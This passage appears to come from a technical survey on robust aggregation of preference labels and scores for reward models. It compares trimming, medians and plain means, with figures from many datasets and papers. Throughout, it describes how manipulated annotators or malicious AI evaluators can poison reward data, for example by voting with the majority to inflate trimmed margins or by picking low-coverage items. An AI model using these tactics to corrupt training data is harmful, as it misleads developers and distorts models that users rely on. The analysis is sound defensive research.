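This is acceptable in consensus theory because the theory was built for problems such as combining sensor readings, where any value in the honest range will do. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) gives choosing a meeting point as another example. A reward model, however, is meant to measure which answer is better and by how much.

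Some work on consensus sets a stricter target, landing near the honest median. *A Fair and Resilient Decentralized Clock Network for Transaction Ordering* (2023) measures the distance by counting places in the sorted list of honest values. It shows that in a network with unpredictable delays and only 3F + 1 agents, this target guarantees no more than the honest range. A single collector can do better, because by the inequality above, the median of all ratings is at most about F/2 places from the honest median. But one place can be a whole point, as for answer B, where the pooled median is 4 and the honest median is 3.

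### Could a cleverer rule do better?

Suppose seven annotators give 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. There are at least three explanations:

- The two 1s are false, and the honest mean is 4.
- Two of the 4s are false, and the honest mean is 2.8.
- Everyone is honest, two annotators noticed a factual error that the others missed, and the mean is 3.14.

The list is the same under both explanations, so any rule that uses only the list must return the same number for both. Trimming returns 4, which is correct under the first explanation and more than a point too high under the second. A compromise of 3.4 would be off by 0.6 under both. Pirani and colleagues describe a version of this problem for networks, where an agent can lie about its starting value, then follow the protocol and never be caught.

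Allouah and colleagues turn this into a general limit. They rate each rule by a coefficient κ, defined so that

$$(\text{pooled value} - \text{honest mean})^2 \le \kappa \times (\text{variance of the honest values})$$

The inequality must hold whatever the bad values are. It has been proved that no rule can have a κ below F/(n − 2F), which is 2/3 for seven ratings and F = 2, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) lists the same limit. The trimmed mean's κ comes fairly close to this limit and shrinks towards zero as the assumed share of bad values does. The upper bounds on the median's κ never fall below a fixed constant, because even without an attack the median of lopsided ratings can differ from their mean. Trimming is therefore a good rule by this standard, and the remaining error comes mostly from disagreement among honest annotators, which no method of combining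 the ratings can remove.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as F approaches half of n. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) bounds the squared error of the trimmed mean by a measure of the spread among honest values times 2F(n − F)/(n − 2F)². With seven values, the multiplier on the spread is 0.48 for one bad value, 2.2 for two and 24 for three. These are upper limits, and actual errors are usually smaller.

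### How much do honest annotators disagree?

Ratings from real projects vary more than readings from working thermometers. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how reliably a single annotator's ratings match the others' in HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models, and found 0.62 for helpfulness but only 0.26 for coherence. Helpfulness matters more for most reward models. Annotators agree on it a good deal, but they still differ often enough that an attacker's ratings can pass as ordinary disagreement.

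*HelpSteer2* (2024) already discards outlying ratings, by a different rule. It collected up to five ratings per sample on a five-point scale and kept the three that agreed most. It then dropped samples where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. Together with the vendor's own checks, these steps removed roughly half of all annotations.

Unlike trimming, keeping the three closest ratings doesn't guarantee a result within the honest range. Suppose three honest annotators give 2, 4 and 5, and two manipulated ones both give 1. The closest three are 1, 1 and 2, so the rule keeps both false ratings and drops two honest ones. The sample also passes the check for disagreement. Trimming with F = 2 would have returned 2, which is low but honest. The rule favors ratings that are close together, and annotators who coordinate can easily give matching ones.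 HelpSteer2 also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, which might have caught such a pair if they did this often.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same selection to graded comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. They report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect). They attribute this partly to strict recruitment and partly to the filtering itself, so the figure is a poor measure of how much annotators disagreed before the outliers were removed.

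### Pooling scores from AI evaluators

Some systems use AI models as raters and pool their scores in one step. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes one called DecentLLMs. Several worker models answer a question, and evaluator models score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The evaluators exchange scores once, through a broadcast protocol that stops a bad evaluator from sending different scores to different recipients. Each honest evaluator then computes the geometric median of each answer's scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and the answer with the highest result wins. With only one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

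Jo and Park tested the system with eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They then added bad evaluators that gave full marks to a bad worker's answer and zero to all others. A correct answer won with up to six bad evaluators, but the bad answer won with seven, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority.

Jo and Park didn't compare the geometric median with a plain average, but their scores allow it. The eight honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the bad answer 181. Each bad evaluator adds 100 points to the bad answer and none to the best one, so a plain average would have kept the best answer ahead with five bad evaluators but not with six. The geometric median tolerated six, only one more. An ordinary median of the total scores would have tolerated all seven, because the lowest honest score for the best answer was 66 and the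 highest for the bad one was 39. Those ranges don't overlap, which is when the honest-range guarantee protects the order.

The geometric median of five separate criteria has no such guarantee. Pirani and colleagues report that when each participant submits d numbers and F participants are bad, finding a point certain to lie among the honest values requires at least (F + 1)(d + 1) participants. For five criteria and seven bad evaluators, that would be at least 48 evaluators.

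The honest evaluators agreed that the bad answer was poor because Jo and Park had made it obviously bad by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. Jo and Park acknowledge that the method becomes vulnerable when honest evaluators' scores vary widely and a bad answer is good enough to earn some high scores.

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies the same kind of pooling with 13 AI judges, mostly in panels of three. It recommends the geometric median over trimming because the median doesn't require choosing F, which lets bad scores through if set too low and discards good ones if set too high. The faults it studies include some that occur in practice. For example, the software records zeros when a judge's output is malformed, which affected a third of the smallest judge's scores on one multilingual set.

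The geometric median's benefit depended heavily on the type of fault. When bad judges randomly gave each criterion the minimum or maximum score, it reduced the error by about 19% compared with averaging. It outperformed averaging by orders of magnitude when bad scores could be arbitrarily large, but a simple check that scores lie on the scale would also catch those scores. When judges were merely imprecise, averaging was the best method.

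Acharya and colleagues also found that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of three was equivalent to only about one and a half independent judges. Jo and Park suggest letting evaluators debate before scoring to reduce their disagreement. Debate would bring back the repeated updates used in consensus, but Acharya and colleagues warn that it makes the scores depend on one another, which their guarantee doesn't cover.

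## What does trimming do to a choice between two answers?

Preference labels usually have only two possible values, so a vote for answer A can be written as 1 and a vote for answer B as 0. The average of an item's n labels is then A's vote share. When the labels are sorted, all the 0s come before the 1s, so trimming F labels from each end removes F votes for B and F votes for A.

If k of the n labels favour A, k − F of those votes remain among n − 2F labels. A's trimmed share is therefore

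$$\frac{k-F}{n-2F}$$

If either answer has fewer than F votes, trimming removes them all and the other answer's share becomes 1. Suppose A has seven of ten votes and F = 2. Trimming leaves five votes for A and one for B, so A's share rises from 0.70 to 0.83.

### The winner stays the same but the margin grows

Trimming removes the same number of votes from each side, so the answer that was ahead stays ahead. A developer who only wants to know which answer won can count the votes without trimming. Trimming also cannot undo a successful attack. If honest annotators prefer A by four votes to three and two manipulated annotators vote for B, B leads by five to four, and trimming with F = 2 leaves B ahead by three to two.

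The size of the lead does change. Subtracting one half from the trimmed share gives

$$\frac{k-F}{n-2F}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{n}{n-2F}\left(\frac{k}{n}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Trimming thus multiplies the share's distance from an even split by n/(n − 2F), until the share reaches 0 or 1. The factor is 1.67 for ten labels and F = 2, and 5 for five labels and F = 2. In the second case, only one label remains and it always matches the majority, so a majority vote is equivalent to trimming as many labels as possible.

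The factor also magnifies the part of the margin that comes from manipulated annotators. Suppose the honest annotators split evenly and F manipulated annotators vote as a bloc. Switching the bloc's votes from one answer to the other changes the plain vote share by F/n and the trimmed share by F/(n − 2F). With ten labels and F = 2, those changes are 0.20 and 0.33. Trimming increases the bloc's influence because a manipulated vote for B looks exactly like an honest one, so the filter removes F votes from each side regardless of who cast them.

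These results depend on labels having only two values. If annotators can also declare a tie, which counts as one half, trimming can erase a narrow win. For example, with F = 2, two votes for A and eight ties become six ties. With graded comparisons, trimming can reverse the result. On a scale from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), the grades −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1 have a mean of −0.6, which favours A, but trimming with F = 2 leaves a single 1, which favours B. Most developers keep only the direction of a comparison, so the two-valued case matters most.

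### Ten votes, two of them manipulated

Few datasets have ten or more labels per item, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced one in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. The table below gives A's share for F = 2 with ten labels, of which eight are honest and two come from manipulated annotators who vote together.

| Honest votes, A–B | Honest share | Plain share, both vote B | Trimmed share, both vote B | Plain share, both vote A | Trimmed share, both vote A |
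|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7–1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 6–2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5–3 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 4–4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Trimming guarantees that every surviving label lies within the range of the honest labels. When the honest annotators are unanimous, that range is a single value, so trimming recovers it exactly. If even one honest annotator disagrees, the range runs from 0 to 1 and the guarantee no longer excludes any label.

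The table also shows that trimming changes the attackers' best tactic. They distort the plain share most by voting against the honest majority, and the trimmed share most by voting with it. On the 6–2 item, two extra votes for A raise the trimmed share to 1.00, 0.25 above the honest share. Two attackers can shift the plain share by at most 0.15, by voting for B. Voting with the majority would suit someone who wants an AI system to favour long or flattering answers more strongly than people already do.

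The point at which trimming starts to help follows from the same comparison. Let p be the fraction of honest annotators who side with the honest majority. By opposing that majority, the attackers can move the plain share by pF/n. By joining it, they can move the trimmed share by pF/(n − 2F), or by 1 − p if the share reaches 1 first. As long as n is at least 3F, the trimmed share has the smaller worst-case error only if

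$$p > \frac{n}{n+F}$$

For ten labels and F = 2, more than five-sixths of the honest annotators must agree. Only two of the five items, 8–0 and 7–1, meet this condition. On the 4–4 item, the worst error rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

Trimming also does harm when nobody is manipulated. If all ten annotators are honest and split 8–2, trimming removes both dissenting labels and raises the majority's share from 0.80 to 1.00.

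Careless annotators cause a different problem. Their random answers pull the share towards one half and trimming pushes it away again, but the two effects don't cancel. Suppose eight attentive annotators each choose A with probability 0.8 and two careless ones choose it with probability 0.5. The plain share averages 0.74, which is 0.06 below the attentive annotators' 0.8, and the trimmed share averages about 0.86, which is about 0.06 above it.

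### How often do annotators agree?

The value of trimming depends on how many real items are close to unanimous. Researchers often publish the rate at which two annotators agree, and the five-sixths threshold can be converted to that rate. If five-sixths of annotators prefer A, two picked at random choose the same answer (5/6)² + (1/6)² ≈ 72% of the time.

Agreement can pass this level when annotators have detailed criteria. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of around 80% in a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers. Agreement is lower on social questions. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels for every item. All three chose the same label for 39% of items, two matched for 53%, and all three differed for 8%. Guessing would have produced full agreement on only 6%, so the annotators' judgements overlapped considerably, but at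 least one annotator still disagreed on most items.

Annotators also disagree about answers to everyday chatbot requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These counts leave out pairs on which everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference, so they understate how often labels differ. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others the opposite one.

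Deleting a dissenting label is useful only if the label is a mistake, so the reasons for disagreement matter as much as the rate. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, some people want a 53-word reply and others a 356-word one. Unclear prompts were a factor in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%. Most of the dissent that trimming would remove from these datasets therefore reflects taste or a reasonable reading of the prompt.

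Some disagreement in preference labels comes from people being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less stable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better.

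Whether annotators can declare a tie also matters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and agreed only moderately. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. If a developer forbids ties, some of them become votes for A or B, which trimming can't distinguish from firm opinions.

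Trimming can also make published agreement figures higher than the raw labels would give, because it deletes the labels that disagree most. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied HelpSteer2's filter, which keeps the three closest labels, to graded comparisons. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.843. Also excluding the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

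A reward model trained partly on the filtered comparisons still scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and ranked first among more than 140 models as of 1 October 2024. But each RewardBench item has one answer marked as correct, so the score measures how well a model picks that answer, not whether its margins match how divided people are.

### What happens to the rewards

A reward model trained on vote shares learns margins as well as winners. Under the Bradley–Terry model, k votes out of n imply a reward gap of ln(k/(n − k)). After trimming, the gap becomes

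$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{k-F}{n-k-F}$$

With seven votes out of ten and F = 2, the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.61. With eight votes, it grows from 1.39 to infinity, because the trimmed share is 1 and no finite gap fits that perfectly. Training would keep pushing the two rewards apart for as long as it ran. An attacker can cause this on a 6–2 item by adding two votes to the winning side.

In practice, other items and limits on training stop the gap from growing forever. Suppose a dataset contains many similar items, and each annotator prefers the concise answer with probability 0.8. A reward model trained on all the untrimmed labels will learn a gap of 1.39. Trimming each item's ten labels with F = 2 before training raises the average share preferring the concise answer to about 0.92 and the gap to about 2.4. The reward model would then predict that 92% of people prefer the concise answer, even though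 every annotator was honest and careful. Having more items doesn't help, because trimming removes dissent in the same direction every time.

Majority labels are the extreme case of trimming, and two groups of researchers have compared them with fuller records of the votes. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on majority labels and one on every individual label. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, the majority-trained model gave the preferred answer an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on individual labels. Majority labels also made the model favor one answer more strongly on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, where the figures were 0.66 and 0.58.

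Keeping all the votes only partly helped. Both models gave contested pairs about the same reward gaps as pairs that people agreed on. A model has to predict disagreement from the text of the two answers, and the standard Bradley–Terry model has only one number per answer to represent it.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found that majority labels produce larger reward gaps than vote shares do. The effect on accuracy was mixed. For reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, majority labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% with MultiPref data but lowered it from 79.4% to 77.7% with HelpSteer3 data. Majority labels also tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

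Majority labels and vote shares differed more when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model. They scored its answers with a separate, stronger reward model. When each reward model only picked the best of several finished answers, majority labels and vote shares performed about equally well. During reinforcement learning, the language model trained with majority labels soon got worse, because it learned to produce answers that its reward model overrated. This is only indirect evidence against exaggerating margins, because a model rather than a group of people scored the answers, and none of the labels had been trimmed with a moderate F.

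### When the plain mean beats the trimmed mean

Manipulated votes do limited damage to a plain average because each vote can only be 0 or 1. The same limit applies in reward model training, which uses gradients to determine how to change the model's parameters to fit the data better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's gradient with respect to the reward gap is the label minus the predicted probability that A wins. Flipping a label changes this gradient by exactly one, so no single label can have an unlimited effect on it.

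*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of limited attack in distributed training. Computers called workers each hold their own data and send gradient information to a server, which updates a shared model. Poisoned workers have wrong labels but otherwise follow the procedure, which makes them weaker than Byzantine agents.

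The theory begins with a limit on every robust rule. A rule has robustness constant ρ if its output is never further from the honest mean than ρ times the distance of the most distant honest value. Peng and colleagues prove that, when the poisoned fraction δ is below one half, every such rule must satisfy

$$\rho \ge \min\left\{\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta},\,1\right\}$$

For two bad values in ten, the bound is one-third. Since δ = F/n, the first term equals F/(n − 2F), which is also the width of the range over which a bloc can move the trimmed share of an evenly split item.

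The proof uses lists of 0s and 1s, so it applies directly to votes. Take eight votes for A, counted as 1, and two for B, counted as 0. If the votes for B are false, the honest annotators are unanimous and every honest vote equals their mean, so a robust rule must return exactly 1. But the same list could arise if the votes for B are honest and two of the votes for A are false. The honest share for A is then 0.75, and the rule still returns 1 because the list is the same. Its error is 0.25, one-third of the distance from 0.75 to the honest votes at 0. The plain share is 0.80 in both cases, so its error is larger than the robust rule's when the honest annotators are unanimous (0.20 against 0) and smaller when they disagree (0.05 against 0.25).

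Peng and colleagues then bound the error that remains after long training. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, which measures how different the honest workers' data are. When the data differ so much that poisoned gradients are about as far from that average as some honest ones, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants:

| Rule | Remaining squared error |
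|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² |
| Best possible for any rule that doesn't know who is poisoned | δ²ξ² |

The plain mean matches the best possible rate for any poisoned fraction. The trimmed mean's bound is larger by the square of n/(n − 2F), the factor by which trimming widens a voting margin. With ten workers, the bound is 2.8 times as large if two are poisoned and 25 times as large if four are. When honest workers have similar data, the trimmed mean can do better, because poisoned gradients then lie much further from the average than honest ones do, and the plain mean does worse in proportion to that distance.

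The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned, and mostly followed this pattern. In one attack, the poisoned worker changed the label of every handwritten digit b to 9 − b, so a 2 became a 7. With a simple classifier and similar data on every worker, the plain mean was clearly less accurate than the trimmed mean and three other filters. When each digit's images were assigned to a single worker, the plain mean was the most accurate of the five. Neural networks trained on similar data reached nearly the same accuracy with the plain and the trimmed mean. When the workers' data were very different, the plain mean was again the most accurate and the trimmed mean failed.

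A larger set of runs trained small neural networks on the digits, with six degrees of difference between workers and six rates of label flipping. The plain mean was more accurate than the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations, although sometimes by as little as 0.01 percentage points. Six of them show the trend:

| Difference between workers' data | Labels flipped by the poisoned worker | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
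|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Small | All | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Moderate | None | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Moderate | All | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| Very large | None | 94.6% | 80.1% |
| Very large | All | 85.1% | 72.6% |

When workers had very different data, trimming lowered performance by over 14 points even though no label was wrong. This is probably because a worker with images of only one or two digits sends unusual gradients, and the filter discards them, so the model loses information about those digits. Trimming discards the votes of honest annotators who disagree with the majority in much the same way.

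However, the plain mean was not always the best choice. When the honest workers' data differed moderately and every poisoned label was flipped, a filter called LFighter reached 94.5%, compared with 83.3% for the plain mean. LFighter sorts the workers' gradients into clusters and discards the ones that look poisoned as a group, so it uses more than the size of each value. It lost this advantage when the honest workers' data differed most.

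These experiments averaged gradients from computers to train image classifiers. No one compared answers or gave preference labels, so the accuracy figures can't be used to predict how much trimming would harm a reward model. The lower bound does apply to preference labels, because its proof needs only 0s and 1s. The experiments add evidence that the tension it describes can affect a trained model, and that differences among honest participants are what make trimming harmful.

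Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied networks without a server, like those in resilient consensus. Each agent trains its own model, exchanges it with its neighbours and combines the models it receives. They compared a weighted average with several filters, including the trimmed mean. When agents' data differ greatly, the weighted average's error depends on the poisoned fraction of the whole network. Even with the best filter of the type they analysed, the error depends on the largest poisoned fraction in any honest agent's neighbourhood, which can be much higher.

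They tested this with ten agents, one of them poisoned, in three networks. When the agents had similar data, the filters did well in all three. When their data was very different, the weighted average was among the best rules in a network of two tightly linked groups, and it was the best in the two sparser networks. In one of the sparser networks, the trimmed mean lost much of its accuracy because the single poisoned agent made up a third of some honest agents' neighbourhoods.

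## Does a limit on bad annotators overall limit them on every item?

Trimming needs a limit on the number of bad labels on each item. A developer is more likely to have an estimate for the whole workforce, for instance that at most one annotator in ten is manipulated. Consensus theory has both kinds of limit. F-total limits the number of bad agents in the whole network, and F-local limits the number among any one agent's neighbors.

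An F-total limit always implies an F-local one, because no neighbourhood can hold more bad agents than the whole network. The same is true of annotators, but the resulting limit is too loose to be useful. If 10 of 100 annotators are manipulated, no item can have more than 10 manipulated labels. Trimming requires at least 2F + 1 labels per item, so a guarantee for every item would take 21 labels on each, and most items get five or fewer.

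The estimate is more useful if the developer assigns annotators at random. Most items will then get few manipulated labels, and the developer can calculate how many will get more.

### Random assignment

Suppose a pool of N annotators contains M manipulated ones, and each item goes to n different annotators drawn at random. The number of manipulated labels on an item then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

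$$P(b \text{ manipulated labels}) = \frac{\binom{M}{b}\binom{N-M}{n-b}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator is the number of groups with b manipulated and n − b honest annotators, and the denominator is the number of all possible groups of n. With 10 manipulated annotators among 100 and three labels per item, there are 161,700 possible groups. Of these, 45 × 90 = 4,050 contain two manipulated annotators and 120 contain three. Manipulated annotators therefore hold a majority on about 2.6% of the items (4,170/161,700).

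The table gives the expected counts for 100,000 items.

| Labels per item | At least one manipulated label | More than one | More than two | Manipulated majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 27,300 | 2,580 | 74 | 2,580 |
| 5 | 41,600 | 7,690 | 664 | 664 |
| 10 | 67,000 | 26,200 | 6,000 | 3 |

With one label per item, manipulated annotators decide one item in ten. With five labels they decide 0.66% of items, and with ten almost none. The assumption behind trimming fails much more often. Trimming one label from each end of five assumes that at most one is bad, which is false for about 7.7% of items. Trimming two from each end of ten assumes that at most two are bad, which is false for 6%.

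Recruiting more people doesn't help if the manipulated fraction stays the same. In a very large pool with 10% of annotators manipulated, 0.86% of five-label items have a manipulated majority, slightly more than in the pool of 100.

In a dataset of this size, the assumption will almost certainly fail on some items, so the developer can't rely on the consensus guarantee for every item but can have a good idea of how often it will fail. The result can still be right when the assumption fails. For example, if two of an item's five annotators are manipulated, the three honest ones still outvote them, provided they agree with each other.

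### Contested items take fewer votes

When the honest annotators on an item disagree, attackers can win without being a majority. With five labels, B needs three votes, so two manipulated votes are enough if one honest annotator prefers B, and one is enough if two honest annotators do.

The same formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the pool still has 100 annotators, and the 10 manipulated ones always vote for B. If 80% of the 90 honest annotators prefer A, the pool contains 72 votes for A and 28 for B, and B wins whenever at least three of the five drawn votes come from the 28. For comparison, the pool would split 80 to 20 if the 10 had the same opinions as the honest annotators. All figures are again per 100,000 items.

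| Honest annotators who prefer A | B wins without manipulation | B wins with manipulation | Increase | Increase with one label per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 664 | 664 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 5,300 | 13,200 | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| 60% | 31,400 | 42,400 | 11,000 | 6,000 |

Collecting five labels instead of one reduces the attackers' gain by a factor of 15 when honest annotators are unanimous. It makes almost no difference on the 80% items and nearly doubles the gain on the 60% items, because a majority vote magnifies small changes when the vote is close. Even under attack, a majority vote of five labels still matches the more popular answer more often than a single label does. Trimming equally from both ends never changes the winner of a two-way vote, so these figures also apply if the developer trims.

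Contested items are not a small remainder: Zhang and colleagues found many of them in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### How many labels do real items get?

Many datasets have only one label per comparison, which leaves nothing to trim. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. The practice seems to have lasted. *ResponseRank* (2025), which studies how to learn the strength of preferences, uses MultiPref data but draws one of the four labels on each pair at random to simulate typical RLHF data collection.

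The public datasets with several labels per item mostly have three to five:

| Dataset | Labels per item | Annotators | What its makers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 3–5 | More than 6,400 | All but the three closest labels; items with large disagreement |
| Community Alignment (2025) | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts; one on prompts that annotators wrote | 3,603 | More than 350 annotators who failed quality checks |
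| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 3–5, on average 3.41 | About 1,000 | All but the three closest ratings; items with large disagreement; some annotators |
| MultiPref (2024) | 4 | 227 | Nothing in forming the official label, which is a majority vote |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 1 | 115 | A few annotators with very poor data; the weakest preferences |

Only the two HelpSteer datasets remove outlying labels from an item, and none of the five trims a fixed number from each end.

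HelpSteer2's samples also don't all have the same number of labels. According to *HelpSteer2*, each sample first went to three annotators, and two more were added only if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The average of 3.41 annotators per sample implies that about a fifth of samples got five. This is a sensible use of money when the errors are honest, but a manipulated annotator who knows the rule can stay within two points of the others and avoid bringing in additional honest ratings.

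*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced Community Alignment, which relies on checks of the annotators. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests in which only one response was related to the prompt. Annotators who failed two or more had to leave. These tests should catch careless annotators, but a manipulated annotator has no reason to fail them.

### When assignment isn't random

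The calculation so far assumed that attackers label whatever items they are assigned. Now suppose the same 10 annotators can choose their items. If 100,000 items each receive five labels and every annotator labels the same number of items, the 10 supply 50,000 of the 500,000 labels. Three labels make a majority of five, so by working together they can control 50,000/3, or about 16,700 items. That is 25 times as many as under random assignment, and they can choose which subjects those items cover.

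Annotators who write their own prompts can corrupt an item's label without coordinating. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that in Community Alignment and in PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators, the person who writes a prompt also supplies the preference label. Each of these items has only one label, so a single dishonest annotator can determine it. That annotator also writes part of the item, which the threat model here doesn't allow. Community Alignment asked people to talk to the model about something that represented their values, such as religion, family or politics, so its single-label items are concentrated on subjects that someone might well want to manipulate.

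HH-RLHF worked in a similar way. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held conversations with a model, chose between two replies at each turn and continued from the one they chose. The researchers selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement. Workers later turned out to agree with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Someone who wrote interesting conversations but labelled them dishonestly could have passed this selection.

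Requiring specialists leaves fewer annotators for some items. Wang and colleagues used separate groups for HelpSteer3-Preference's general, scientific, coding and multilingual items. They required a relevant degree for the scientific items, software engineering experience for the coding items and fluency for the other languages. These requirements should improve the honest labels. But only 2.2% of the multilingual samples, or about 180, are in Polish, and so few samples don't need many annotators. Suppose eight people labelled them and three were manipulated. If three of the eight were chosen at random to label each item, manipulated annotators would be the majority on 29% of the Polish items, even though they would make up less than 0.05% of the project's annotators.

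MultiPref has a milder version of the problem. Two of the four labels on each pair come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two come from ordinary crowdworkers. If at most 10% of the whole workforce is manipulated, the percentage among the experts in one field could still be much higher. Two manipulated experts who receive the same pair can turn a clear result into a tie.

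Some annotators also do far more work than others, so a limit on the share of bad annotators may not keep the share of bad labels equally low. Five of the 56 contractors provided around half of the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser. If those five had been manipulated, 9% of the workforce would have compromised that half. About 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of HH-RLHF's data at the stage when the researchers chose whom to keep. In a small team, each person can have a lot of influence even when the work is divided equally. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so an average contractor did about 2.5% of the work.

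Newer datasets have larger workforces. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, which is roughly 0.3% of the comparisons if those conversations were of typical length. MultiPref's 41,844 labels average about 184 per annotator, but the work appears to have been uneven. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) split the dataset by date and found only 80 annotators with at least 50 labels in the earlier part and at least 10 in the later part. Some of the others may have worked in only one period, so this is weaker evidence than a count of labels per person would be.

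A developer can prevent much of this by assigning items at random within each specialist group and capping how much one person may label. These steps would bring the project closer to the hypergeometric figures, but they don't help with items that have only one label.

### Limiting each rater's influence

A different approach drops the assumption that most of the labels on an item are honest. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, study systems in which each person scores only a few of an enormous number of items, such as online videos. Some videos will have no honest scores. A malicious rater who scores one of these is the majority there, so neither trimming nor a median can help.

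They therefore ask for a limit on how far any one rater can move any score, whoever else has rated the item. Write θ for everyone's ratings, θ₋ᵥ for the same ratings without those of rater v, and Voteₐ for the final score of item a. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if, for every possible θ, v and a,

$$|\text{Vote}_a(\theta) - \text{Vote}_a(\theta_{-v})| \le L$$

Removing one rater changes a score by at most L, so F malicious raters can move it by at most F × L from where it would be without them. This bound holds however the malicious raters are distributed, even if the developer doesn't know F.

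#### Why the mean and the median don't qualify

The mean fails because one rater can set it to any value. If the other m ratings add up to S, a rating of (m + 1)x − S makes the mean x.

The median resists that attack, but it fails when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose 1,000 people rate an item 0, another 1,000 rate it 2L, and the rule for ties picks the median closest to zero. The median is then 0, but one more rating of 2L moves it to 2L, twice the permitted change of L. This happens for any L and any number of raters, as long as the two groups are equal in size. Under a different rule for ties, the median still fails if the gap between the groups is wide enough.

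The trimmed mean fails in the same way. With F = 1, ratings of 0, 0, H and H have a trimmed mean of H/2, and adding another H raises it to 2H/3. The difference, H/6, grows without limit as H increases.

These proofs allow ratings of any size. On a bounded scale, a score can't move further than the width of the scale, so the mean and the median do satisfy the definition if L is large enough. But a single rater could still move an item's score across much or all of the scale, so satisfying the definition this way gives no useful protection.

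#### The regularised median

Allouah and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary median. Their quadratically regularised median of the ratings θᵥ is the value of z that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{v} |z - \theta_v|$$

The sum alone is smallest at the median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, the neutral score an item has before anyone rates it. A smaller L makes this pull stronger.

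Suppose an item's only rating is a positive number x. While the item's score z is below x, raising z lowers the sum at a rate of 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of z/L. These rates are equal at z = L, so the final score is L, or x if x is smaller. With L = 1, ratings of 100 and 1,000,000 both give the item a score of 1.

The general proof works the same way. Adding one rating changes the slope of the expression by at most 1 at any point. The penalty makes the slope rise by at least 1/L for every unit of z, so the added rating can't shift the lowest point by more than L.

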